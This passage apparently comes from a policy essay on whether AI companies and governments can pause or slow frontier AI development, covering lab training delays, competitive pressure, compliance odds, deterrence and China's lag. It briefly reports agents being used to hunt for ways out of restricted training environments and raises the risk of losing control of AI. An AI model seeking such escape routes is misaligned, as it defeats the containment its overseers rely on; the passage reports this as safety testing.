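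OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. It first held back its largest run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It then paused training of its most capable models because of the internet access in September. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no incident prompted it.

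So companies can stop for weeks at a time without a pledge that requires it, but in each of these cases the company itself decided when to stop and when it was ready to resume. Anthropic presents its new measures as experiments, and Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply to a pause that included every relevant country, and Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would favour one.

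### Whether competition breaks the rules

One argument that restriction will fail is that when a company holds back first, rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Martin warns in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

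Even fairly reliable companies would probably not all keep to the rules for long. Suppose ten companies could each start an intelligence explosion, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying in any given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten comply for five years is only 8 percent. If inspections and penalties raised each company's yearly chance to 99.5 percent, the five-year chance for all ten would be 78 percent.

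Governments may be harder to restrain than companies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the hazardous abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They fear that officials in a race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

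Their alternative is deterrence. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on its data centres, and the threat of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. This could enforce a limit on large projects without a treaty. It could also start a war if one side misread what the other was doing. And a state would have to find a project before it could sabotage it.

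The argument that restriction can hold relies on the small number of organisations that can train the leading models today. If the law binds all of them, none gains by being the least careful. Amodei compares this to the rules for aviation and medicines. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, which is weak evidence that restraint need not frighten investors, since share prices move for many reasons.

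Rules that slow American AI companies would probably slow Chinese ones too, which weakens the usual objection that China would catch up. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already worked, so they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American laboratories closely. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or on automated research to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect domestic rules to slow China, and suggest that the US could start with these and seek an international agreement later.

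ChinaTalk finds that holding back public releases would protect the lead even better, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But a company that holds back a release can still use the model for its own research, so this would not interrupt the software loop.

A lead of some months is useful only against rivals who need similar resources. Byrnes expects a method that needs so few resources that, he thinks, tens of thousands of organisations and individuals could use it once it was known. He sees only one way to slow things down deliberately, which is for a group well ahead of the others to keep the algorithm secret and use its lead for testing. He expects that to gain a few months at best.
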